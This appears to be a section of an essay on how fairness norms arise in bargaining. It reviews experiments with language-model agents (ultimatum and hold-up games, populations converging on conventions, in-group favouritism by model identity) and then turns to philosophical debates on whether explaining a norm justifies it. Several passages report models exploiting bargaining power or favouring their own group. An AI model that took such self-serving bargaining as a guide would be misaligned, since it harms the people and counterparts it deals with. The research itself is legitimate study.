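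Later and larger models are better at recognising when an offer is worse than their fallback. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups and told each to get the most for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three had to approve it. Otherwise, each group got its fallback. The table shows one game, with the product that the Nash solution maximises.

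| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 2,880 |
| Alternative | 57 | 47 | 50 | 640 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | – |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

In one typical game, the proposer went for 77 points, the requesting group's representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. Of the final set of 60 games, six ended in a deal that helped all three groups. That rose to 31 when the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. The mistakes were in the proposals, since voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the losing side rejected all 83 that would have left it below its fallback.

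The fallback therefore worked as a floor, much like the outside options in Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's experiment with people. But it protected a group only if that group had a veto. When GPT-4.1 played a similar game under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 made some group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both made every group better off.

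Models can also exploit an advantage when it is easy to see. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reproduces a negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents in which the first needed the second's help to reach its goal and the second needed no help. The second agent asked for 20 points in return for helping, explained that it held the stronger position, and got 18. This single example shows only that such a result is possible.

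### Does more reasoning lead away from equal splits?

The most one-sided divisions come from some of the most capable models. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a game where a seller can spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer then names a price, which the seller can only accept or refuse. The seller has already spent any investment by then, so the last step is an ultimatum game, and a seller who expects a selfish buyer will not invest.

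In an earlier experiment with people, sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs, even though nothing guaranteed them a decent price. Neither model ever invested as a seller. As buyers, the models nearly always offered 0 or 1 and the sellers accepted, so the buyer kept almost everything, whichever model it was. Yao and colleagues also asked buyers what they would pay for a product that the seller had already adapted, and none offered more than 1 of the 22.

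Yao and colleagues instructed both models to maximise profit, but when they removed that sentence, no investment decision changed and the offers stayed just as low. By contrast, in Bin Tareaf's experiments, telling the smaller models Gemma-2 or Qwen3-8B to be self-interested completely ended their cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Smaller models may also share more because they misjudge the other side. Yao and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna make offers to buy from a program that would sell for almost nothing. Both often paid far too much. When the instructions explained how the program would react, Haiku stopped overpaying and Luna's losses from overpaying fell by half. If Haiku had been trying to be fair, the explanation should not have changed its offers.

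Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides reasoning, so it is harder to tell whether reasoning itself causes the change. Teo's review includes a 2024 study by Kitadai and colleagues in which play in the ultimatum game moved closer to the theoretical solution as the agents' reasoning improved. Potter and colleagues cite two studies in which reasoning models often free-rode on others' contributions. Affonso tested two models with and without extended reasoning and found little difference in their cooperation rates, which were 26.5% and 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 39% and 40% for both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. But in Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma, asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step cut its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points.

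The effect of better reasoning should also depend on the game. In an ultimatum game, working backwards from the responder's choice leads to a tiny offer, so better reasoning should reduce equal splits. In the demand game, reasoning alone cannot select an equilibrium, and if the other player is likely to demand half, demanding half is the best choice. Most of the evidence that reasoning makes models less fair comes from games like the ultimatum game, or from games where selfishness is the best choice whatever others do. This evidence gives little reason to expect that better reasoning will end equal division between equals.

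### Copied norms

A language model's equal split is weak evidence for any evolutionary account of fairness, because the model may have copied it from text. Binmore thinks people bring habits from everyday dealings into the laboratory. A model can pick up the same habits from text without having had the dealings in which they are useful.

Some results look very much like copying. When refusing an ultimatum offer paid 40 points, Qwen3-32B began to refuse offers of 30 or less but still accepted 33 and 37. People often draw the line near there when refusing pays nothing, but here the model would have earned more by refusing every offer below 40. Bin Tareaf also changed the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating always paid more, yet the same model cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it could still gain by defecting at the end. *Sparks of Rationality*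 (2026) found that prompts meant to induce sadness or disgust made most models refuse more unfair offers, as these emotions do in people, and suggests that the models may have learned this well-known result from their training data.

Teo argues that copying should bring models close to equilibrium play, because they can retrieve the textbook solution to a familiar game instead of working it out. This argument fits the offers of 0 or 1 in Yao and colleagues' games, but not the finding in Teo's own review that models tend to share more equally than people do. Human text contains both textbook solutions and examples of ordinary sharing, and a model might reproduce either.

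Researchers can test whether a model is copying a familiar answer by changing the payoffs so that the answer becomes wrong. Yao and colleagues did this with a contract that normally makes it worthwhile for the seller to invest. They changed the numbers so that the buyer would buy whether or not the seller invested, and investing only added a cost. None of the 48 sellers invested, so those models were following the payoffs. The test doesn't settle why the same models made such low offers as buyers, because for those offers the textbook answer matches the payoffs whatever the numbers are.

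Irrelevant details of a prompt can also change a model's choices. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A preference about outcomes should not depend on the order of a list, so results from a single prompt don't show that a model prefers fairness.

Repeating a public goods game helps to separate tastes from habits in people, but it is less informative about models. In Bin Tareaf's version, contributions fell in only one of the eleven models with enough data and rose in seven. A model that adjusts little to what it earns would produce the same pattern, so the result need not mean that models care more about the group than people do.

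Developers also shape these habits after the initial training on text. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. This later training is a kind of selection, but it mostly rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, not success in bargaining. A norm that a model learns this way can persist even if it loses the model's owner money in every negotiation, and it can disappear in the next version for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

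## Would AI agents that learn from each other reach human-like norms?

Language models learn habits of sharing from text and from their developers' feedback. Those habits may change once many agents interact, because agents react to how others treat them and owners keep the versions that do best. Experiments give good support for the claim that agents can reach some norm, but much less reason to expect that different groups of agents will reach the same norm or that it will resemble a human one.

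### Do AI agents meet the models' conditions?

In the evolutionary models, people interact often, copy whoever does well, start from roughly equal positions and, in some versions, watch each other or leave bad partners. AI agents could satisfy several of these conditions more easily than people do. They can bargain thousands of times a day, and an owner can copy a successful agent exactly. But an agent with no stored memories treats every encounter as its first, so repetition matters only if something carries experience from one encounter to the next.

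Copying can change how a group of agents behaves even when no agent remembers anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions that a model reads first. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. No agent knew how the market paid. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when wrong answers cost money. It fell to 10% when longer answers cost money, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes.

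A bargaining norm could change in the same indirect way. If owners select agents for being cheap to run, and cheap agents happen to accept low offers, low offers will spread even though nobody selected for them. Copying can also introduce its own bias. In a control group where Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but the model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to write more careful prompts.

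Rough equality between the agents seems to matter too. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the agents' combined actions set a price. The agents behaved alike and held back from their selfish best replies when their valuations differed only slightly, but switched abruptly to selfish play when the gap was large.

Monitoring could give agents a reason to refuse low offers. If proposers in the ultimatum game can see that a responder has accepted a low offer, they have little reason to offer that responder more. Logs could make AI agents very easy to monitor, though companies may not want to share their logs.

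### How populations of agents settle on a norm

The clearest evidence of agents reaching a convention comes from a game like choosing which side of the road to drive on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) created populations of 24 copies of one model. Randomly paired agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but no information that it belonged to a population. With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use the same letter, in three cases by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also settled on one letter.

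The winning letter depended partly on how agents reacted to earlier encounters. When the only letters were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 at first chose each about half the time. By their third encounter, they chose M 56% of the time because they reacted differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next in only 45%. We therefore can't predict a population's norm just by testing agents one at a time. In a bargaining game, a similarly small bias in how a model reacts to a refusal might determine who gets 7 units and who gets 3.

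Some of these conventions were also fragile. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. To convert everyone else, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with.

The agents in this game don't care which letter wins, so it leaves out the conflict of interest in bargaining. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied a game with such a conflict in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents took turns as donor and recipient, and a recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, donations tended to rise among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, rise only slightly among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fall among GPT-4o agents.

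Even the Claude populations learned to cooperate in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. This looks like two basins of attraction with a border near one half, though five runs can't establish that. The models are also old by now. As Pilgrim and colleagues note, the design can't rule out that generosity spread because new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies, rather than because generous strategies did better.

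The initial norm may matter even more when agents don't copy each other's strategies. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents managed a shared resource and adjusted their behaviour only through what they read in their prompts. They stayed closer to the initial norm than agents did in simulations with explicit strategy copying.

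Reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour to earn more reward, give mixed results when they learn to bargain. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) reviews three cases. Lewis and colleagues found that training negotiators to maximise their own reward destroyed the rough equality they had learned from human dialogues. Chawla and colleagues found that selfish training need not have this effect if the course of training is suitably designed. Zhang and colleagues' agents converged on nearly equal splits in a market whose rules favoured such splits. Selfish learning therefore doesn't determine the division by itself, as we would expect in a game with many equilibria.

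### Copies that bargain with copies

Two copies of a model with the same instructions will often make the same demand. An agent that demands 7 and mostly meets its own copies will therefore mostly get nothing, while one that demands 5 will do well. The same positive correlation between strategies helped half demanders in Skyrms's model. Among AI agents, it exists wherever agents meet copies of themselves more often than chance would predict, even without relatives or neighbours. This could happen within a company that runs all its agents on one model.

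An agent may also take this into account when it chooses. If it is certain that its copy will make the same demand, then demanding 3 gets it 3, demanding 5 gets it 5 and demanding 7 gets it nothing. This reasoning is controversial because it treats the agent's choice as evidence about the copy's choice, even though one doesn't cause the other.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. They define b as the chance that, if you change your strategy, the other agent makes the same change. When b is 0, the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, as with exact copies, each agent chooses the strategy that is best if both use it.

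We can apply their idea to the unfair mixture in the 3-5-7 game. Suppose both agents demand 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 otherwise, so that each averages 3. An agent that considers switching to 5 expects

5b + (1 − b) × 5 × 3/7

This is more than 3 once b is above 0.3. Agents that reason this way don't need to be exact copies to abandon the unfair mixture.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether real models reason this way by telling nine of them how similar the other player was in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt based the similarity score on coin tosses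 or die rolls, so a dishonest partner could probably win their cooperation with a made-up number.

Copies follow the same rule, but they don't always make the same demand. For example, the rule "demand 7 as a buyer and 3 as a seller" works well between two copies. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the same models that kept nearly everything as buyers settled for almost nothing as sellers. Meeting copies favours equal division when the two sides have no distinct roles.

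### Model identity as a group tag

Agents that can recognise their own kind can also recognise outsiders. The name of an agent's model or developer could then serve as a group tag. In the tag models, such a tag is enough for a norm to emerge in which one group takes 7 and the other takes 3.

Models do react to such names. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game in which each could contribute up to 10 points per round. They told some models that the other player was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. This changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, but not in a consistent direction. Three of the four models generally contributed less with a supposed copy when instructed to favour the common good, and more when instructed to be selfish. Most differences shrank to less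 than 1 point after Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the other player's name.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to studying division. Chen put agents from 18 models into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested whom the agents favoured when they could also keep points for themselves. The label alone produced only about 2 points of favouritism. For 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the history of those ten rounds added roughly 3.5 to 8 points, and the favouritism extended to strangers with the same label.

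Chen replaced the real history with invented ones to find out what the agents had learned. The table shows how many more points agents then gave to the member of their own group than to the member of the other group.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
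| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models copied what they had seen their group do, whether it benefited their own group or the other one. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

The history therefore matters a great deal, and the agents make it themselves. Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 divided the points evenly from the start, so they saw only even splits and kept making them. But Astra and Sonnet would probably follow an unequal norm if they joined a population that already had one. The earliest agents in a market therefore have an unusually large influence on its norms.

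Chen's agents could also leave their groups. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 92% to 100% of agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave a group whose members had singled them out for bad treatment. When the groups differed only in wealth, agents almost never accepted a free move to another group. They seem to leave partners who mistreat them, but unlike the weak individuals in Debove and colleagues' simulations, they don't seem to look for better ones.

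These experiments have two important limits. Recipients couldn't refuse what they got, so nobody had to bargain. The size of the effects also depended on how the task was worded, and putting it in plain prose removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini.

### When both sides bring a reasonable norm

If two companies train their agents separately, the agents may fail to agree when they meet, even if each company's agents have settled on a sensible way of dividing things. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

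| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| They follow one coin toss | 3, 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

An agent that maximises the total payoff chooses Bach, one that protects the worse-off player chooses Stravinsky, and one that follows the Nash bargaining solution tosses a coin. None of these rules favours a player for being player 1 or player 2. But if one agent insists on the largest total and the other on protecting the worse-off player, both get 0 in every round. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

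In one study, reinforcement learners trained in several games and were then paired with learners they had never met. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, strangers usually cooperated, since there is only one obvious way to do so. In games like the one above, strangers with the same norm did slightly worse than partners who had trained together, and strangers with different norms did much worse.

In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid, the clash depended on who held which norm. On a scale where 1 is the best result by some norm, one learner that maximised the total and one that disliked inequality scored 0.12. When they swapped norms, they scored 0.92. This is probably because each player at first held the norm that favoured itself, so one took extra coins to even things out and the other punished this as cheating, whereas after the swap each asked for less than the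 other was willing to give.

Stastny and colleagues then built learners that could switch norms when they detected a disagreement. Making only one of the two players flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player. But a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's norm, so owners have a reason to make their agents inflexible.

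### Accepting an unfair offer only some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a compromise between giving in to unfair deals and refusing them outright. Under his proposal, an agent should accept a deal it thinks unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the agent thinks fair.

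In Yudkowsky's example, two agents can get 12 each by cooperating fully and 8 each if they fail to agree. The first thinks 12–12 is fair, and the second thinks 11–13 is. The first agent should refuse 11–13, since accepting it would reward others for adopting ideas of fairness that favor them. But it can accept 10–11, because both agents get more than 8 and the second gets less than the 12 it could have had by accepting equal shares.

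An agent that can only accept or refuse can get the same effect by accepting with some probability, as Shlomi explains in a forum comment. Suppose a responder thinks a 5–5 split is fair, and both sides get nothing if it refuses. It accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough to keep the proposer's average payoff below 5.

| Offer (responder–proposer) | Accept slightly less than | Responder's average | Proposer's average | Average waste |
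|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 83% of the time | 3.3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 3–7 | 71% | 2.1 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 1–9 | 56% | 0.6 | 5 | 4.4 |

A proposer who knows this policy gains nothing by offering less than 5. The policy also reduces what the responder gets from low offers, as the last column shows. A responder that accepted every 3–7 offer would get 3 instead of 2.1, so refusing helps it only if that leads to better offers. Yudkowsky's agents can read each other's source code, so they know the policy in advance. Agents without this ability would have to build a reputation for following it.

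If the proposer sincerely believes that 3–7 is fair, the offers may never improve. Suppose the two agents take turns proposing and both follow the rule. The second agent thinks the first deserves only 3, so it accepts 5–5 slightly less than 60% of the time. On average, the first agent then gets about 2.6 units and the second about 4, and about a third of the total is wasted. Both agents still do much better than if they never agreed.

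A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each agent gets what the other thinks it deserves. Here that would be 3 and 5, which is better for both. But an agent's payoff would then not depend on its own standard of fairness, so it would lose nothing by claiming that the other deserves nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, such a claim lowers the agent's own payoff, though the loss can be small. *Cooperative Oracles* gives an example using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0. Each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8, and for each unit it falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other lose a further 0.1. They end up with about 0.77 each.

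The deterrent weakens when the proposer has an alternative to a deal with the responder. If a refusal leaves the proposer with 2 units, the responder has to accept a 3–7 split less than 60% of the time to deter it, instead of less than 71%. If the proposer can find someone else who always accepts, no rate of refusal by the first responder will deter the unfair offer. The ability to leave a partner, which protected the weak in Debove and colleagues' model, here protects proposers who make unfair offers, unless most responders follow the rule.

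Yudkowsky also takes the fair division as given and doesn't say how to find it. The proposal reduces what agents lose when their norms differ, but it doesn't give different populations the same norm.

### Would the norm resemble a human one?

For agents in identical positions, an equal split seems the most likely norm, since human text, dealings with copies and the evolutionary models all favour it. That would resemble a human norm, but almost any theory predicts an equal split in this case. Human norms also adjust shares for need, effort and status, and there is much less reason to expect agents to make the same adjustments.

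Language models can imitate human bargaining. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), language-model agents with profiles based on survey data offered an average of 41 out of 100 in the ultimatum game, which is within the usual human range, but they did so before any process had selected among them. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents began with the same habits in both markets but behaved completely differently 25 rounds later.

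The agents already react to groups differently from people in some ways. People often judge a cheat from their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same. Several of Chen's models instead gave a cheat from their own group 1 to 4 points more than an outsider who cheated.

Agents may also face different pressures than humans did. Binmore traces human sharing to insurance against hunger. An agent whose owner can always pay for more computing has little use for such insurance. Agents with tight budgets and unpredictable workloads might have more use for it, and they seem more likely to develop a norm of giving to whoever has run short.

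## Does explaining a fairness norm justify it or undermine it?

Even if a population of people or AI agents settles on a norm and keeps to it for generations, we can still ask whether they ought to follow it. David Hume pointed out that a conclusion about what people ought to do doesn't follow from premises that only describe how things are, and evolutionary models supply only premises of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* raises the same problem for theories about the function of morality, since showing what a norm is good for doesn't show that anyone is obliged to follow it. Philosophers who conclude from an explanation that a norm is justified or undermined therefore have to add a premise, and they add very different ones.

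### A norm that serves everyone

Hume wanted to know why people feel obliged to respect property and keep promises, when they have no natural inclination to do so as they have to care for their children. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, reconstructs Hume's answer in two stages. In the first, self-interest leads people to a rule that meets four conditions, and everyone knows that it meets them:

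- Everyone follows the rule.
- Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
- Everyone prefers to follow it if the others do.
- Everyone prefers a world in which people follow it to a world with no rule.

In the second stage, people develop moral feelings about the rule. When someone breaks it, bystanders sympathise with the victim and disapprove. For Hume, the obligation consists only of that disapproval. Sugden's version starts from the resentment people feel when someone deliberately harms them by frustrating an expectation they had good reason to hold. Others who follow the rule share this resentment.

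We can turn this into an argument that explaining a norm vindicates it:

1. People are obliged to follow a rule if others would disapprove, out of sympathy, when they break it.
2. People come to disapprove of breaking a rule that everyone follows and benefits from.
3. There is no further standard that such a rule could fail to meet.

So a norm of this kind has all the authority a norm can have. The claim about psychology is plausible, and it fits Binmore and colleagues' finding, in an experiment, that students' ideas of fairness followed what their group had ended up doing.

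But very unequal norms can meet Hume's conditions too. If the norm gives blues 7 units and greens 3, nobody gains by breaking it alone, and even greens do slightly better than they would if there were no rule and everyone made demands at random. If a green then demands 5, a blue who demands 7 with good reason to expect it gets nothing. By Sugden's account, the blue will resent this and other rule-followers will sympathise. The green is then the wrongdoer for asking for an equal share, because only the green's demand frustrates anyone's expectations.

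Greens would do much better under equal division, but Hume's conditions only compare a rule with having no rule. Widespread disapproval of people who break a norm is also weak evidence that the norm does anyone much good. According to the encyclopedia's newer entry, *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work implies that almost any norm can become stable if enough people are willing to punish violators.

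The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf raises a related objection about people who can't contribute anything, such as those with severe disabilities from birth. Hume imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, and concluded that we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice.

Sugden replies that Hume also recognised obligations of humanity, which can be just as strict. He illustrates this with a group of workers, one of whom falls ill in each period. The others decide whether to contribute to a collection, and only workers who have contributed when required can expect help. If a few people can never contribute, the group can decide to treat them as if they always had. Nobody then gains by refusing to help them, and people come to feel bound by the amended rule. Sugden accepts that this rule doesn't benefit both sides, but thinks the group would adopt it out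 of humanity. This seems right, but the original rule, which gives these people nothing, is just as stable.

Once people follow the amended rule and feel obliged to, Sugden doesn't see what it would mean to ask whether it is really a rule of justice. The disagreement is over whether there is any further standard to judge it by. If an obligation is nothing more than shared disapproval, greens who live under a 7–3 norm that everybody accepts have no complaint. Anyone who thinks they have one, whether or not anybody recognises it, must hold that there is a further standard.

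### Reform without authority

Binmore agrees with much of Hume's psychology but doesn't claim that it gives norms any authority. He writes that he has "no source of moral authority at all", and that everyone else is in the same position. He regards his hopes for a better society as accidents of his history and culture. If enough people with similar hopes are in or near positions of power, they can change the social contract simply because they want to.

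He nevertheless ties reform closely to the norms people already hold, because nobody will accept a reform as fair if its burdens and benefits look unfair by established custom. Reformers should therefore work out which social contracts are feasible before asking which is best. Binmore doubts that a campaign against slavery could have achieved anything in the ancient world, where even Aristotle believed that some peoples were slaves by nature.

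This is sensible tactical advice, but the models suggest that early dissent matters more than the advice implies. When neither side has a fallback, a group that takes 7 does better to settle for 5 once about 29% of the other group demands 5. A reformer who persuades 10% is about a third of the way to that threshold, even though nothing has visibly changed.

Others object to the relativism itself. In *Review of Natural Justice, Ken Binmore* (Widerquist, 2009), the philosopher Karl Widerquist takes Binmore to hold that justice is whatever the prevailing social contract requires, and that an act is immoral if society can usually punish it effectively. On this view, a slave who tries to escape acts immorally, and so does anyone who calls for abolition where doing so is a crime. Widerquist also thinks Binmore offers a false choice between accepting relativism and denying that culture shapes our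 beliefs. Someone could accept that influence and still believe in a universal morality, though nobody knows for sure what it is. Finally, he objects that if reformers may pursue any stable and efficient arrangement they like, no direction of reform is better than another.

Binmore could partly answer this by saying that "immoral" here only describes a society's rules, and that he is free to hope the slave gets away. But then learning that an act is immoral gives people no reason to avoid it, apart from the risk of punishment.

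Lahno (2006), in *Making Sense of Categorical Imperatives*, disputes Binmore's claim that only hypothetical imperatives, of the form "if you want this, do that", make sense. Lahno argues that a scientific view of morality doesn't commit us to this claim, because Hume's theory of promising is scientific in Binmore's sense yet leaves room for unconditional commands. Lahno also argues that if Binmore is right about how morality evolved, our moral practice must contain such commands. This is plausible because people can predict each other's behavior better when they follow a norm without stopping each time to ask whether it suits them. Binmore may therefore be right that norms survive because they serve people's interests, but wrong about what people mean when they call something unfair.

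### Would we believe it anyway?

Binmore is content to say that fairness has no special authority. Debunking arguments are meant to trouble people who think it does. The philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce both published influential versions in 2006, about moral beliefs in general. Applied to fairness, the argument runs:

1. Biological or cultural evolution led people to believe that equal shares are fair.
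2. It would have done so whether or not equal shares really are fair.
3. If we would hold a belief whether or not it was true, and we have no separate evidence for it, we are not justified in holding it.

We are therefore not justified in believing that equal shares are fair. Joyce compares moral beliefs with a belief about Napoleon acquired by taking a pill. The belief may be true, but someone who learns about the pill needs other evidence before relying on that belief. Arithmetic is different, because we can't explain why counting helped our ancestors without assuming they mostly got the sums right.

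Street argues against moral realism, the view that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. If evolution had nothing to do with such truths, it could have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist could answer that evolution led us to them because knowing them helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks it is simpler and better to say that some attitudes made people behave in useful ways. Street concludes that we should give up realism, while Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs lack justification.

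The models fit the second premise well, since the replicator dynamics do not represent whether a demand is fair. Equal division succeeds among people who look alike because it avoids waste.

The premise applies equally to unequal norms. If blues take 7 and greens take 3, both groups may come to believe that blues deserve more, whether or not they do. Their belief also depends on chance. In Bruner's simulations of groups of equal size, each group was equally likely to end up with the larger share, so different early bargains could have led the same people to believe that greens deserve more. The belief that equals deserve equal shares depends less on chance, since it evolves from most starting points. That makes it more predictable, but not more likely to be true.

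A defender of equal shares might argue, without appealing to intuition, that if two people's positions are exactly alike, any reason for giving more to one is an equally good reason for giving more to the other. Nash's symmetry condition expresses the same idea. But the argument assumes that people need a reason to take more than others, and a debunker will say that evolution gave us that belief too, so it may not be the separate evidence that the debunking argument allows for. It also doesn't help greens unless we add that colour is no reason for a larger share, which is another moral belief.

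The debunking argument therefore can't discredit unequal norms without also discrediting the norm of equality, because it applies just as much to the belief that a 7–3 norm is unjust.

Conventionalists can avoid the debunking argument by denying that truths about fairness are independent of our norms. If "fair" means whatever our shared norm requires, people who grow up with the norm will usually be right about what is fair, just as drivers usually know which side of the road to use. But this also makes it true, in the blues' and greens' society, that blues should take 7. Debunking therefore threatens equal and unequal norms alike if moral truths are independent of practice, and threatens neither if practice creates them. Anyone who wants to criticise only the unequal norm has to rely on a moral belief that the argument hasn't undermined, such as that an accident of history can't justify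 a smaller share.

Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that Binmore's account is vulnerable to moral scepticism. He thinks the conventionalist reply reduces morality to behaviour and leaves nothing special about fairness norms. He prefers forms of conventionalism that emphasise the reasons that establish a convention. These reasons seem a promising way to tell norms apart. People who divide equally can say that neither has the better claim, while blues may be able to say only that they have always taken 7. We still have to judge which reasons are good.

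### Is demanding half a belief about justice?

Both the vindicating and the debunking arguments assume that evolution explains what people believe about fairness, but Skyrms's model explains only how much they demand in bargaining. D'Arms and colleagues mention "substantial doubts" about whether a tendency to demand half has much to do with a concept of justice, but set them aside to test the model.

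The doubts are reasonable, because Skyrms's populations would reach equal division in the same way if their members had no thoughts at all. Besides demanding half a cake, someone with a concept of justice can judge how two strangers divide something, feel guilty about taking too much, or decide that what everybody does is wrong. D'Arms and colleagues cite the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued in 1982 that evolutionary explanations of justice should try to explain the feelings that surround it, not particular principles such as equal division.

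Sugden's account of resentment fills part of this gap by explaining why people blame those who break a rule, but it does less to explain how people come to criticise the rule itself. A green who thinks the 7–3 norm is unjust isn't resenting a broken expectation, since blues have done what everyone expected. Perhaps people extend a feeling about broken rules to the rules themselves, or perhaps they can reason about justice in ways that evolution didn't specifically shape. If they can, the debunking argument is somewhat weaker, because its first premise no longer accounts for all our beliefs about fairness. The demand-game models can't be used to decide between these explanations, because they don't include agents' opinions about norms.

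### Does a fair bargain reward threats?

Some norms seem suspect because they reflect what each side could do to the other. The standard example comes from *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), in which the philosopher Richard Braithwaite tries to arbitrate between two neighbours who disturb each other with their music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each would most like to play alone, and his second choice is for the other to play alone. But Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, while Matthew prefers both playing to silence.

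The numbers in this table are invented to show how the method works, with Luke's payoff first.

| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays | 0, 3 | 10, 4 |
| Luke is silent | 4, 10 | 3, 0 |

Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains that Braithwaite built on a scheme by the game theorist Howard Raiffa. We first imagine that each man tries to get as far ahead of the other as he can. Both would play every evening, which would put Matthew 3 points ahead. They then cooperate in the way that does best for both while preserving that lead.

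Suppose they take turns and Matthew plays on a fraction q of the evenings. Luke averages 10 − 6q and Matthew averages 4 + 6q, so Matthew is ahead by 12q − 6. This equals 3 when q is 3/4, so Matthew plays on three evenings out of four. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same answer if the disagreement point is both of them playing. If Matthew disliked the noise as much as Luke does, and minded silence as little, they would each get half the evenings. Matthew gets the extra evenings only because a breakdown would hurt him less.

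The method also requires a common unit for the two men's utilities, which Braithwaite derived from the geometry of a parabola. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that two neighbours would accept an arbitrator's advice based on geometry.

John Rawls objected to the whole approach. In a passage from *Justice as Fairness* quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), he denies that giving to people "according to their threat advantage", or according to their political power, wealth or native endowments, is a basis for political justice. He holds that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

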